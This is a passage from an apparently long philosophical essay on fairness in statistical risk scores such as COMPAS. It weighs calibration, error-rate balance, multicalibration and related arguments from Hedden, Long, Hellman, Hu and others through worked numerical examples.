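Long thinks the case may be real, and that there are many reasons to believe pretrial detention is systematically worse for black defendants and black communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the same possibility as a hypothetical. Neither work measures the difference, and greater harm from detention would not be enough to establish the case, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of that harm to the harm from missed offences. If missed offences also do more harm in the group that suffers more from detention, because the victims live in the same neighbourhoods, the two effects could cancel out, or the threshold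 for that group could fall.

A defender can accommodate the objection by revising premise 2. People would then be alike when they pose the same risk and errors about them would do the same harm, and a single rule (detain only when the expected harm of release is greater than that of detention) would apply to everyone. This keeps Aristotle's principle but gives up the claim that estimated risk alone makes people alike for a decision. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't sort people by race. The harm of detention varies within every group, and a judge can ask whether a particular defendant has a job to lose or children to look after. A threshold for a whole group is less precise, since it gives the same allowance to members who would lose little and denies it to people outside the group who would lose a great deal.

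Another problem is whose losses should count. Counting only effects on the defendant ignores the harm to families and neighbourhoods. But if officials may consider every effect on other people, they would have a reason to detain irritating defendants more readily, since fewer people would miss them. Long mentions Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser's intermediate view that officials may count effects on others only when those effects are specific to members of the group. Long does not choose between these positions.

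None of this is a case for equal error rates. The adjustment depends on how bad errors are, not on the base rates, so it would equalise error rates only by coincidence. If needless detention did more harm in the group with the lower base rate, that group would get the higher threshold, and the gap in false positive rates would grow. But Long gives error rates some indirect weight. When a large share of a community's law-abiding members are in jail, each further needless detention may do more harm than it would elsewhere. A high false positive rate would then make each false positive more harmful, which would raise the threshold that equal concern requires for that community.

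## Whether an equally accurate score treats like cases alike

People with the same calibrated risk score can have different risks, because calibration is a fact about averages. A thousand people can have an average risk of 44% even if none of them has a risk of 44%. Yet defenders of a risk score often answer complaints about its error rates by pointing out that it is calibrated. They argue that people with the same score have the same risk whatever their group, so the score treats like cases alike. Northpointe made this kind of argument in its reply to ProPublica.

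### Calibrated scores that hide differences in risk

In the worked example, group A has 600 people whose risk is 60% and 400 whose risk is 20%, while group B has 300 and 700 people at those risk levels. Suppose an agency discards the facts that distinguish A's two risk levels and gives all 1,000 people in A a score of 44%, the group's base rate, but leaves B's scores unchanged. The scores are still calibrated within groups, because 440 of the 1,000 people in A have the outcome and B's scores are as accurate as before. The agency then labels everyone with a score above 40% high risk.

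| Risk before the agency discarded the facts | Labelled high risk in A | Labelled high risk in B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 of 600 | 300 of 300 |
| 20% | 400 of 400 | 0 of 700 |

The threshold is the same for everyone, yet 400 people in A get the label while 700 people in B with the same risk do not. Raising the threshold to 50% would reverse the advantage, because nobody in A would get the label, including the 600 people whose risk is 60%, while the 300 people in B with that risk still would.

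Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this trick with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. In their example, a bank wants to turn away black applicants without appearing to. Black and white people in the same zip code default about equally often, but black applicants live in zip codes where defaults are relatively common. The bank scores everyone by zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated by race, and it can cite them to justify refusing nearly all black applicants, including many who would have qualified if it had considered their finances. The bank loses profit by doing this, which suggests it is not simply responding to risk. An inexperienced developer could unintentionally do the same damage by leaving out information that predicts repayment.

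Calibration is an even poorer guide when a tool reports categories such as "low" and "high". Corbett-Davies and Goel construct a case in which a developer uses a lower cut-off for one group and the resulting categories are still calibrated. Using the same cut-off for everyone can also produce categories that are not calibrated. Suppose "high risk" means a risk above 50%. In one group, everyone above that line has a risk of 60%, while in another, half have a risk of 60% and half a risk of 90%. The label will be right 60% of the time in the first group and 75% of the time in the second.

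These cases count against a common argument for the defence, but not against the defence itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour a single threshold, but they want officials to apply it to the most accurate risk estimates that anyone can produce. They regard the calibration of those estimates as largely incidental to the rule's fairness. To show that a score treats equal risks equally, a defender must therefore show that the developer did not omit available facts that would separate people with the same score.

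### Risk estimated with and without race or sex

Race and sex can be among those facts. In Mayson's New Orleans example, three past arrests indicated a lower risk for a black man than for a white man. In an invented example, 200 black men and 100 white men have three arrests each, and 20% of the black men and 50% of the white men go on to commit a serious offence. A race-blind formula would give all 300 a score of 30%. A court with a threshold of 25% would then detain the black men, whose risk is 20%, and a court with a threshold of 40% would release the white men, whose risk is 50%.

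COMPAS gives women higher scores than men who are equally likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and that this two-point gap persisted across the scale. A court that detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore detain some women while releasing men at higher risk of reoffending. By taking sex into account, it could detain fewer people, especially women, with no loss of public safety. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

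Group membership can also affect how much weight other facts deserve. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Hellman gives the example of unstable housing, which might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people. A tool with access to race could count unstable housing only for white people. Hellman thinks that increasing accuracy like this is the most promising way to make scores fairer, and that American law restricts it less than developers assume.

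Taking sex into account can make a risk score more accurate, but it also gives a man and a woman with identical records different scores. The man can complain that the tool treats like cases differently because of a trait he did not choose. A defender of the tool has to answer that sex is part of what makes the cases alike or unlike. Nobody chooses their age either, and risk tools routinely use it. But many people who accept age as an input would reject race, so the defender needs a reason, beyond accuracy, for allowing some unchosen traits and excluding others.

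### The many groups each person belongs to

Even a tool that takes account of race and sex leaves out other facts, and the philosopher Lily Hu bases a general objection to the argument from calibration on this. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) criticises the idea that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for people in different groups. Hu's main example of someone who holds this view is the philosopher Brian Hedden. He argues that if a score corresponded to one probability for black people and another for white people, using it would seem to amount to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership".

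Everyone belongs to many groups, which creates a problem. Hu imagines eight groups of equal size in which everyone has a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of the outcome. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

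The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the black people and 80% of the white people have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age and by every combination of race and age. It is not calibrated by sex, since 92.5% of the men have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. Emily is a white woman of 20. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these figures the reference class problem, and it has troubled probability theorists since the nineteenth century. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to group her, and Hu finds that defenders assume this without arguing for it.

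A defender also cannot solve this problem by requiring calibration for every group. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could achieve it, because the people an imperfect predictor is wrong about are themselves a group. In the original worked example, the 240 people in A who have a score of 60% but not the outcome form such a group. The score is not calibrated for them, because none of them has the outcome.

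This proof relies on groups that nobody could pick out in advance, since an official scoring a defendant does not know whether the defendant is one of the 240. A score can be calibrated for every group that an official can identify from the recorded facts without predicting outcomes perfectly. It is enough for the score to equal the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. In Hu's table, Emily's score would then be 70%.

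Hu would reply that the choice of recorded facts needs defending just as much. A tool that records race, age and sex still ignores disability, and learning that Emily has a disability might change the estimate again. The point is fair and limits what a defender can claim. People with the same calibrated score are alike relative to the information used, and the choice of that information depends on cost, privacy and law as well as accuracy. But the same is true of any official who acts on incomplete information, including a judge with no score, and Hu grants that everyone faces the reference class problem. The reference class problem undermines the claim that calibration has solved it, but not the practice of acting on the best estimate available.

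Hu says it is "cold comfort" to the person being scored if a defender can claim only that a score of 8 means the same on average for white people as for black people. Emily gains nothing from knowing that the average white person with her score is treated correctly if the tool overstates the risk of women. Hu allows that calibration may still serve as a diagnostic. According to Hu, any criterion that compares groups has the same problem when someone uses it to show that an individual was treated fairly, so the argument does not help supporters of error-rate balance either.

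### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a partial remedy. It requires a score to be calibrated, within a small margin, for every group in a very large collection of overlapping groups, such as all those a developer can define by combining a few recorded facts.

Hu's table shows why this takes more than one correction. If a developer notices that the score is wrong for women and changes it to 67.5% for them and 92.5% for men, the score becomes calibrated by sex but is no longer calibrated by race. Among women with the new score, 70% of black women and 65% of white women have the outcome. A multicalibration algorithm therefore looks for a group in which people with the same score have the outcome more or less often than the score predicts, moves their scores toward the actual frequency, and repeats. Each correction lowers the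 mean-squared error (the first lowers it from 0.160 to 0.144 here), and since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end. With enough corrections, Emily's score approaches 70%.

Multicalibration also detects the trick at the start of this section. The score of 44% for everyone in group A is calibrated for A as a whole, but not for the people in A whose recorded facts indicate a 20% risk. If the collection includes that subgroup, the score fails the test. A redlining bank's scores would fail in the same way if checked separately for high-income applicants.

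Hu argues that multicalibration makes progress only so far as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem, because an imperfect score will always be miscalibrated for some group outside the collection. This is correct, and there is also a practical limit, since a developer cannot reliably measure how often an outcome occurs in a group with only a handful of members. Multicalibration can still provide assurance that the score is not far wrong for a long list of identifiable groups. An official who has to decide about Emily today can reasonably ask for that much, even though it falls short of the one true probability that the phrase "means the same thing" seems to imply.

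### What to believe and what to do

Hellman makes a different objection, which would apply even to a score that meant exactly the same thing for everyone. Equal accuracy bears on what we should believe, because it affects how confident we should be in a prediction, but fairness usually concerns how we should treat people.

Two examples show that the right action depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on what we believe. A mother finds a live bat in the house where her baby has been sleeping. The paediatrician believes that the baby does not have rabies, because it is very unlikely that the bat bit the baby and also unlikely that the bat had rabies, but recommends rabies shots anyway because the disease is fatal if it is not treated soon after exposure. In another case, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. The juror should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial for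 assault, but should find him liable, with the same level of confidence, if Bill is suing him for damages.

Defenders of a single threshold can accept both examples, because their formula already accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under the formula in the previous section, that ratio gives a threshold of 91%, compared with 50% in a civil case, where the two errors are about equally bad. The juror's 75% lies between the two. The bat case also has a threshold, since doctors do not give rabies shots to every child, but it is very low and the risk to the baby exceeds it. An exact estimate is unnecessary there only because the risk is clearly above the threshold, whereas an error in an estimate near the threshold can change the decision.

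Belief and action are distinct, but a distorted belief leads to unequal action when everyone faces the same threshold. PATTERN's points for any recidivism overstate black men's risk relative to white men's, so officials who apply one cut-off to those points will treat some black men more harshly than white men of equal risk. Hellman concedes that accurate beliefs are often important for decisions and that unequal accuracy can be a form of unfairness. Her stronger point is that the direction of the inaccuracy matters. She imagines a professor whose exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Before deciding whether the men have a complaint, we would want to know whether they tend to get better grades than they deserve, worse grades, or both equally often. If some men get undeserved good grades, the well-prepared students of both sexes lose because they can no longer stand out.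 They can complain that the professor could have set a better exam, but Hellman does not regard this as unfairness between men and women.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

A miscalibrated score might sometimes be fair if the direction of its inaccuracy matters. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether it is fair depends on how people use the score. They equate unfairness with discrimination, which they define, roughly, as treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group, by a type of act that leaves the group worse off.

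In their first case, fairness does require calibration. Ann and Bob use a service that tells them how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. A film they have a probability p of liking is therefore worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and they should watch it if p is above 50%. Ann's scores are accurate. If her chances of liking the films are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, she gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation by following this rule. If Bob's chances are spread the same way but his scores are all 20 points too high, he also watches films he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average falls to 0.21. If the service does this to men in general, it discriminates against them.

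Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Loi and Heitz imagine that men and women receive equally many bad recommendations, but that men have a 10% chance of enjoying the films badly recommended to them and women have a 40% chance. A man then loses 0.8 on average from each bad recommendation, and a woman only 0.2. They take this as a reply to Hellman, because miscalibration here directly affects how well people can act.

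In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge uses a high-risk or low-risk label to decide which prisoners to release. The developer has set different thresholds for men and women so that both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so the label is not calibrated. The only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Loi and Heitz argue that men and women then suffer equally on average, so the judge does not discriminate against either.

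This conclusion depends on whom the average covers. The expected harm is the same for each sex among prisoners who would not reoffend, but not among all prisoners if base rates differ. In the worked example, giving group A the same false positive rate as B, 17.6%, would lead to 99 needless detentions per 1,000 people in A and 120 per 1,000 in B, because B has more people who would not have the outcome. If harm is averaged over the whole group, the judge's label would disadvantage the group with the lower base rate. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that a different account of the harm could lead to a different requirement, and that a miscalibrated score might be wrong for reasons other than discrimination. Their case shows that calibration is not always necessary for fairness, under one definition of fairness and one way of counting harm.

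In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a kind of job from which past sexism has largely excluded women. As a result, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the applicant's sex or qualifications.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the committee agrees | 162 | 18 |
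| Unqualified, but the committee thinks otherwise | 32 | 48 |
| Share of positive verdicts that are right | 84% | 27% |

The committee's error rates are equal, at 10% for each sex and each kind of error, but its verdicts are badly miscalibrated. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would find nothing wrong here, because changing an applicant's sex would not change the verdict. Most people would agree that the committee is unbiased. If so, Lippert-Rasmussen argues, we cannot hold all three of these views:

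- miscalibration is not unfair bias in hiring;
- hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect;
- miscalibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen tentatively rejects the third claim, and in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) he again concludes that fairness does not require calibration. To support the first claim, he supposes that the committee gives every man five extra points. A man with a positive verdict could still be more likely to be qualified than a woman with one, so someone who thinks miscalibration is unfair would have to say that men are still the victims of bias, even though the committee is favouring them. To support the second, he considers several differences between the two settings and finds none relevant. For instance, a computer and a committee that reach the same verdict on every applicant are equally fair, and whether the employer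 is the state or a private firm makes no difference to fairness.

Hedden uses a thought experiment about coins to argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. Calibration within groups is the only standard criterion he does not rule out as a requirement. Robert Long goes further and treats calibration as necessary for a fair procedure once the thresholds are appropriate.

The hiring case raises a difficulty for this position. A positive verdict from the committee is equally strong evidence for men and women, because it is nine times as likely for a qualified applicant as for an unqualified one. The results differ only because so few of the women were qualified. For a woman to be as likely to be qualified as a man with a positive verdict, the committee would need evidence about her 13.5 times as strong as its evidence about him. An employer who demanded this would be applying a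 single threshold to the most accurate estimates available, as the defence recommends, and would be penalising women for the sexism that had kept them out of the profession.

A defender can answer that the case is persuasive partly because it leaves out the applications. Past sexism has affected the women's work experience, and work experience is listed on a CV. Once the committee knows what an applicant has done, knowing the applicant's sex may not help it predict whether the applicant is qualified. A careful estimate based on the CV would then be calibrated without special demands on women. The conflict is real only if sex still predicts qualification after the committee has considered everything else, and Lippert-Rasmussen's numbers do not show whether it would.

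The sex-blind COMPAS score also weakens the analogy. Changing a defendant's sex would not change the score, so a test with male and female names would find no bias in COMPAS either. Yet the score overstates women's risk, and women seem to have a legitimate complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen ultimately concludes that miscalibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects a difference in base rates. Women reoffend less often than men, so this exception might excuse the scores that harm them.

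Long's own reasoning has the same gap. He argues that unequal false positive rates give people no reason to wish they belonged to another group, because a black defendant would have received the same score if he had been white but otherwise the same. Lippert-Rasmussen uses this reasoning against calibration, observing that an unqualified man in the hiring case would have the same 10% chance of being mistakenly accepted if he were a woman. But a woman with an inflated COMPAS score wishes that the tool took account of her sex, not that she were a man, so we miss her complaint if we consider only which group she would rather belong to.

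### Calibration as a product of ordinary training

Calibration is neither proof of equal treatment nor always required for it, and it may not be a sign that a developer has taken care to be fair either. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) found that a model trained only to predict well, with no attempt at fairness, tends to become calibrated within groups.

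Their main theorem links two quantities. The first is the calibration gap, the average distance between people's scores and the actual frequency of the outcome among members of their group with the same score. The second is the excess error, the amount by which the model's error exceeds that of the best possible score, which would use all the recorded facts together with group membership. When developers measure error as mean-squared error:

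calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error)

If the excess error is 0.0001, for example, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a single group, the limit is 2 × √(excess error ÷ the group's share of the population). At the same excess error, the limit for a group that makes up 4% of the population is 10 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a standard dataset of 48,842 adults, using 14 facts about each person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary statistical model was approximately calibrated by sex and by race. Removing the relevant attribute (sex or race) from the inputs made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' margins of error still overlapped at every score level. The model was also close to calibrated for groups not specified in advance, including combinations of race and sex. As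 they added training data, the calibration gap shrank, but the difference between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome remained.

The result holds only if the model is flexible enough, there is enough data, and the recorded facts allow a fairly good guess at a person's group. Sex-blind COMPAS scores and PATTERN's points show that tools in use can be miscalibrated for a group. A failed calibration test means that a tool is wrong about a group in a way that a better model might correct. Passing is much weaker evidence, because we would expect it from competent prediction by a developer who had never thought about fairness. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a sufficient standard only where we would be content with ordinary machine learning anyway. A model trained on arrest records that misrepresent who commits crimes can still be perfectly calibrated to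 those records.

The theorem shows that accurate scores must be nearly calibrated, but calibrated scores can still be inaccurate. Giving everyone in group A a score of 44% leaves the calibration gap at zero while raising the mean-squared error for the two groups together from 0.196 to 0.215. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss this loss of accuracy. To find it, the auditor would have to build a second model from all the facts the agency holds and check whether it predicts better.

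## Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

Even the most accurate possible score may have unequal error rates. If such a score treats everybody fairly, unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, and critics of a real score must point to something else that makes it unfair. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructed a case of this kind, and much of the later debate responds to it.

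### Coins in two rooms

Each person in a population receives a coin at random, and a lottery then sends each person to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coins will land heads, Hedden uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. No method could predict better. The method doesn't use the person's room, and the rooms had no influence on the coins.

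Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people whose coins have a 60% chance and 10 whose coins have a 40% chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins labelled 75% land heads, as does 1 of the 8 labelled 12.5%. In room B, 6 of the 10 coins labelled 60% land heads, as do 4 of the 10 labelled 40%. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal.

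| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| "Heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| "Tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31.25% | 48% |

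Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature. His method satisfies calibration within groups and violates the other ten, yet treats nobody worse for being in one room or the other. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. Because he regards the method as perfectly fair, he also denies that violating these criteria is a smaller unfairness that some benefit outweighs.

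Predictive parity is one of the ten. The case therefore counts against Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as against ProPublica's complaint.

Hedden's conclusion covers only one kind of unfairness, treating individuals worse because of a group they belong to. It also covers only predictions, and he accepts that officials can use a fair prediction unfairly. The best response might then be to reform criminal justice or the tax system, or to adopt different risk thresholds for different groups. So his argument supports the formal equality defence on error rates, but not on using a single threshold for decisions.

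### Error rates and the spread of risk

People often say that error rates differ because base rates differ. The coins show that this is only part of the explanation. Write r for a person's risk. If the score is calibrated, the false positive rate to expect is:

false positive rate = (sum of 1 − r for people above the threshold) ÷ (sum of 1 − r for everyone)

In room A, the 12 people above the threshold contribute 12 × 0.25 = 3, and the whole room contributes 3 + 8 × 0.875 = 10. In room B, the 10 people above the threshold contribute 10 × 0.4 = 4, and the whole room contributes 4 + 10 × 0.6 = 10. Both denominators are 10 because the base rates match, but the numerators differ because the people above the threshold in room A are further above it than those in room B.

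A group's error rates depend on how many of its people are close to the threshold (marginal) and how many are well clear of it (infra-marginal). Statisticians and legal scholars call this the problem of infra-marginality. Room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly close calls, so any method makes more mistakes in room B.

The spread of risk can even give the group with the lower base rate the higher false positive rate. Suppose the ten people at 40% in room B had coins with a 20% chance of heads instead. Room B's base rate would fall to 40%, below room A's 50%. But 4 of the 12 people in room B whose coins landed tails would still be false positives, a rate of 33%, above room A's 30%. Under a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate. Long states this as a general rule, but Chouldechova's identity allows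 for exceptions because it includes the positive predictive value and the false negative rate, and both can differ between groups.

Base rates still matter a great deal in practice. Hedden expects real groups with equal base rates to have similar spreads of risk, and in Broward County the difference in base rates was the largest of the three factors behind the gap in error rates. But to work out how large a gap a fair rule would produce, an auditor needs the whole distribution of risk in each group.

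### A student with the wrong grade

Long argues against equal false positive rates without relying on known chances. In Long's example, a course has two discussion sections of 30 students, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. 20 papers deserve an A in section 1, but only 10 do in section 2. The grader sometimes makes mistakes, and 80% of the Bs given in each section are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
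|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs the grader gives | 10 | 20 |
| Mistaken Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as they would have been in section 1. Long answers that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about being in section 2, because the grader would have treated the same paper the same way in either section. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they were in the other. So they have no complaint of procedural unfairness, and if no member has such a complaint, the procedure is not unfair to the group. Suppose the grader had been harsher with section 1 and given it 12 Bs, 3 of them mistaken. Section 1's false positive rate would be only 15%, but Filbert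 would be better off in section 2.

Long also points out that equalising false positive rates can require absurd adjustments. If officials used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, they would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants to equalise the rates, and some black defendants would go without money that white defendants at the same risk received. He thinks the demand for equal rates seems right for detention only because the group with the higher base rate also happens to be disadvantaged. A critic can answer by limiting the demand to mistakes that burden people, since a false positive in the cash scheme benefits the recipient. Error-rate balance would then no longer be a general test of predictions, but it could still apply to detention.

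The argument about Filbert is weaker if the gap between the two sections' error rates was not luck. If the A papers in the two sections had looked equally good, a grader who ignored the section would have mistaken about the same share of them for B papers, so the gap between 10% and 40% means that the A papers in section 2 looked worse. If that was luck, Long is right. But suppose the instructor of section 2 never explained how to lay out a paper, so that students who had mastered the material handed in work that looked careless. Filbert would then have good reason to wish he had been in section 1, because his own paper would have looked better.

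The same difficulty affects the comparison between a black defendant and a white one with the same record. If police stop black men more often, the black defendant might have had a different record had he been white. Long's first step is therefore safe only when group membership has not shaped the evidence.

Long puts Filbert's risk of a mistake at 20%, while Filbert thinks it was 40%. The philosopher Sune Holm gives a reason to take error rates seriously as chances, based on John Broome's principle that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When there are too few kidneys for patients with equal claims, a lottery at least gives them equal chances. If everyone who would not reoffend has an equal claim to release, equal false positive rates might seem to give them equal chances of getting it.

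Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that an error rate is a ratio within a group, not the chance that any given member will be misclassified. Most software is deterministic, so a person's recorded data determine the label. Each person's chance of a false positive is then 0 or 1, even if the group's rate is 40%. A system could also have equal rates for men and women, and for black and white people, while black women fared worse. This defeats Holm's argument, but it also counts against Long's 20%, which is a ratio among papers that received a B. The chance that this grader would misjudge Filbert's paper could have been anything.

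### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that a difference between coins and people undermines the use of Hedden's coin example against fairness criteria for real scores. The label on a coin states a fact about that coin, which anyone could check by tossing it a thousand times, whereas a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to check a risk score. To estimate the chance that a 50-year-old will die of cancer within ten years, researchers follow 1,000 people of that age, count the deaths, and assign the resulting percentage to other people like them. COMPAS likewise estimates a defendant's risk from the later arrests of other defendants.

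Viganò and colleagues think the distinction matters morally because there is a duty to treat people as individuals. They compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from that driver's own history, and the other from the accidents of people of the same age and sex. The second insurer's customers can object to paying for the way other people drive. The duty is not absolute, since an emergency doctor may, and sometimes must, use statistics about a patient's group to save the patient's life.

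This objection targets premise 2 of the defence, which treats people as alike when their estimated risk is the same. If the estimates come from other people's conduct, two defendants with the same score are alike only in resembling people who offended equally often. Viganò and colleagues think it is wrong to judge them on that basis without a justification. Preventing serious harm might justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which might require equal error rates. They conclude that the coin example gives developers no reason to rule this out, but they do not claim to have established it.

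Frederick Schauer has objected that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations, for instance that people who drove badly will go on driving badly. Viganò and colleagues reply that one can generalise from a single person's past without looking at anyone else, as with one coin thrown many times. This is possible, but courts and lenders can rarely do it. Equal error rates also would not remove the wrong they describe, because officials would still judge every defendant by what strangers did. They answer that a condition can matter in combination with other factors even if it does not cure the wrong by itself. That is true in general, but they still need to give a reason for thinking that equal error rates matter.

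Hedden also gives a version of his argument without coins. A lottery assigns borrowers to two rooms, and a calibrated algorithm predicts whether they will default on their loans, though any behaviour and any calibrated algorithm that predicts it would do. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but again nobody is worse off because of their room. So unequal error rates do not seem unfair in themselves, even when lenders learn the scores from group data.

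Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, have some sympathy for the view that the coins differ in kind from real cases, because nobody ever knows a defendant's objective chance of reoffending, but they leave the detailed argument for later. A simpler difference is that a lottery assigns people to the rooms. If it sent half of Hedden's 40 people to each room, it would produce his exact division of the coins only about once in 138 billion draws. His argument requires only that such a case be possible. But when error rates differ widely between large real groups, luck is not a plausible explanation, and something must have made their risks or their records differ. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences both how people behave and which facts about them a score can use.

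### Who can show that they are low risk

A person who will never offend cannot prove it to a judge in advance, and can only offer evidence such as a job, a stable address or a clean record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher D. G. Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and loan default, so a poor person who would repay a loan is hard to distinguish from neighbours who would not. Grant calls this problem evidentiary unfairness.

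The worked example illustrates Grant's point. Of the 680 people in group B who do not have the outcome, 560 have records that put their risk at 20%. Of the 560 such people in group A, only 320 do. The other 240 will behave just as well, but nothing in their records distinguishes them from people who will not. This is another challenge to premise 2, because two people may be alike in what they will do and differ only in whether they can show it.

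A defender can reply that the coins have the same feature. In room B, 4 of the 10 people at 60% have coins that will land tails and cannot show it, and nobody has wronged them. The troubling part of the poor neighbourhood case is why the evidence is missing, which the error rate does not reveal. A higher threshold for group A would also be a crude remedy. Of every five people at 60% whom it spared, three would have the outcome. The 120 people in group B in the same position as the 240 would get no help.

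Better evidence would help people in both groups. Suppose an agency starts collecting reports from employers, which let it split the people scored at 60% into two thirds with a risk of 85% and one third with a risk of 10%. If the threshold is 50% for everyone, the false positive rate falls from 42.9% to 10.7% in group A and from 17.6% to 4.4% in group B. The false negative rates rise slightly, from 18% to 23% in A and from 44% to 47% in B. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6, although A's rate is still about 2.4 times B's.

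On Grant's argument, people therefore have a complaint against an agency that could collect such evidence but does not. This complaint is stronger than the general one that every score should be more accurate, because those who lack evidence are disproportionately people who already have less. When no further evidence exists, the complaint has to be about the disadvantage itself.

### Equal care and the ratio of errors

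The kind of mistake a score tends to make can differ between two groups, and some critics take this as a sign of how much the decision-maker cares about each group. Hellman illustrates the pattern with an imaginary case in which a parole board has scored 100 people from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 60 | 16 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 20 | 5 |
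| Low risk, reoffend | 6 | 22 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 14 | 57 |
| High-risk labels that are right | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

The label is about equally reliable for both groups, but the false positive rate is 6.5 times the false negative rate for the Greens and 0.14 times for the Blues. The board seems as determined not to release a dangerous Green as it is not to detain a harmless Blue. Hellman uses the term "error ratio parity" for when this ratio is the same for both groups. If a jury could convict black defendants on the balance of probabilities but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white ones, everyone would recognise discrimination. She argues that one can state a standard of proof either as a level of confidence or as a ratio between the two kinds of mistake, so a difference in the ratio looks like discrimination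 too.

The philosophers Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they measure care by the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and they treat a difference in this ratio between groups as evidence of unfairness that further facts can rebut. They reject the defence's final inference, that if equal risks are treated equally, nothing is unfair. The redlining bank in the previous section gives a reason to doubt this inference, because it applied one threshold to calibrated scores in order to turn away black applicants.

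However, the ratio can easily mislead as a measure of care. An official who gives each kind of mistake the same weight for everyone will use a single threshold. In the worked example, that threshold produces 240 false positives and 80 false negatives in group A (3 to 1), and 120 and 140 in group B (less than 1 to 1), even though the official takes equal care with both. The ratios can also differ when the base rates are the same, as in Hedden's rooms, where the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B.

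Hellman concedes the point about base rates. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, fair trials would free far more people for each one convicted than if police had arrested only strong suspects. That ratio should be the same only among people who face equally strong evidence. Comparing people on that basis amounts to checking whether they faced the same threshold, so she and the defenders agree on this point. Better evidence of unequal care than any ratio would come from the choices an agency makes before it sets a threshold, such as leaving its points unchanged when it knows they overstate one group's risk.

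Hellman still thinks a difference in the ratio is a reason to investigate. It shows how much a difference in base rates burdens people, which gives an agency reason to spend money checking whether its data are accurate, and to hesitate if the difference reflects an earlier injustice. The defence calls unequal error rates an acceptable byproduct, but Hellman denies that anyone can call them acceptable before making these checks.

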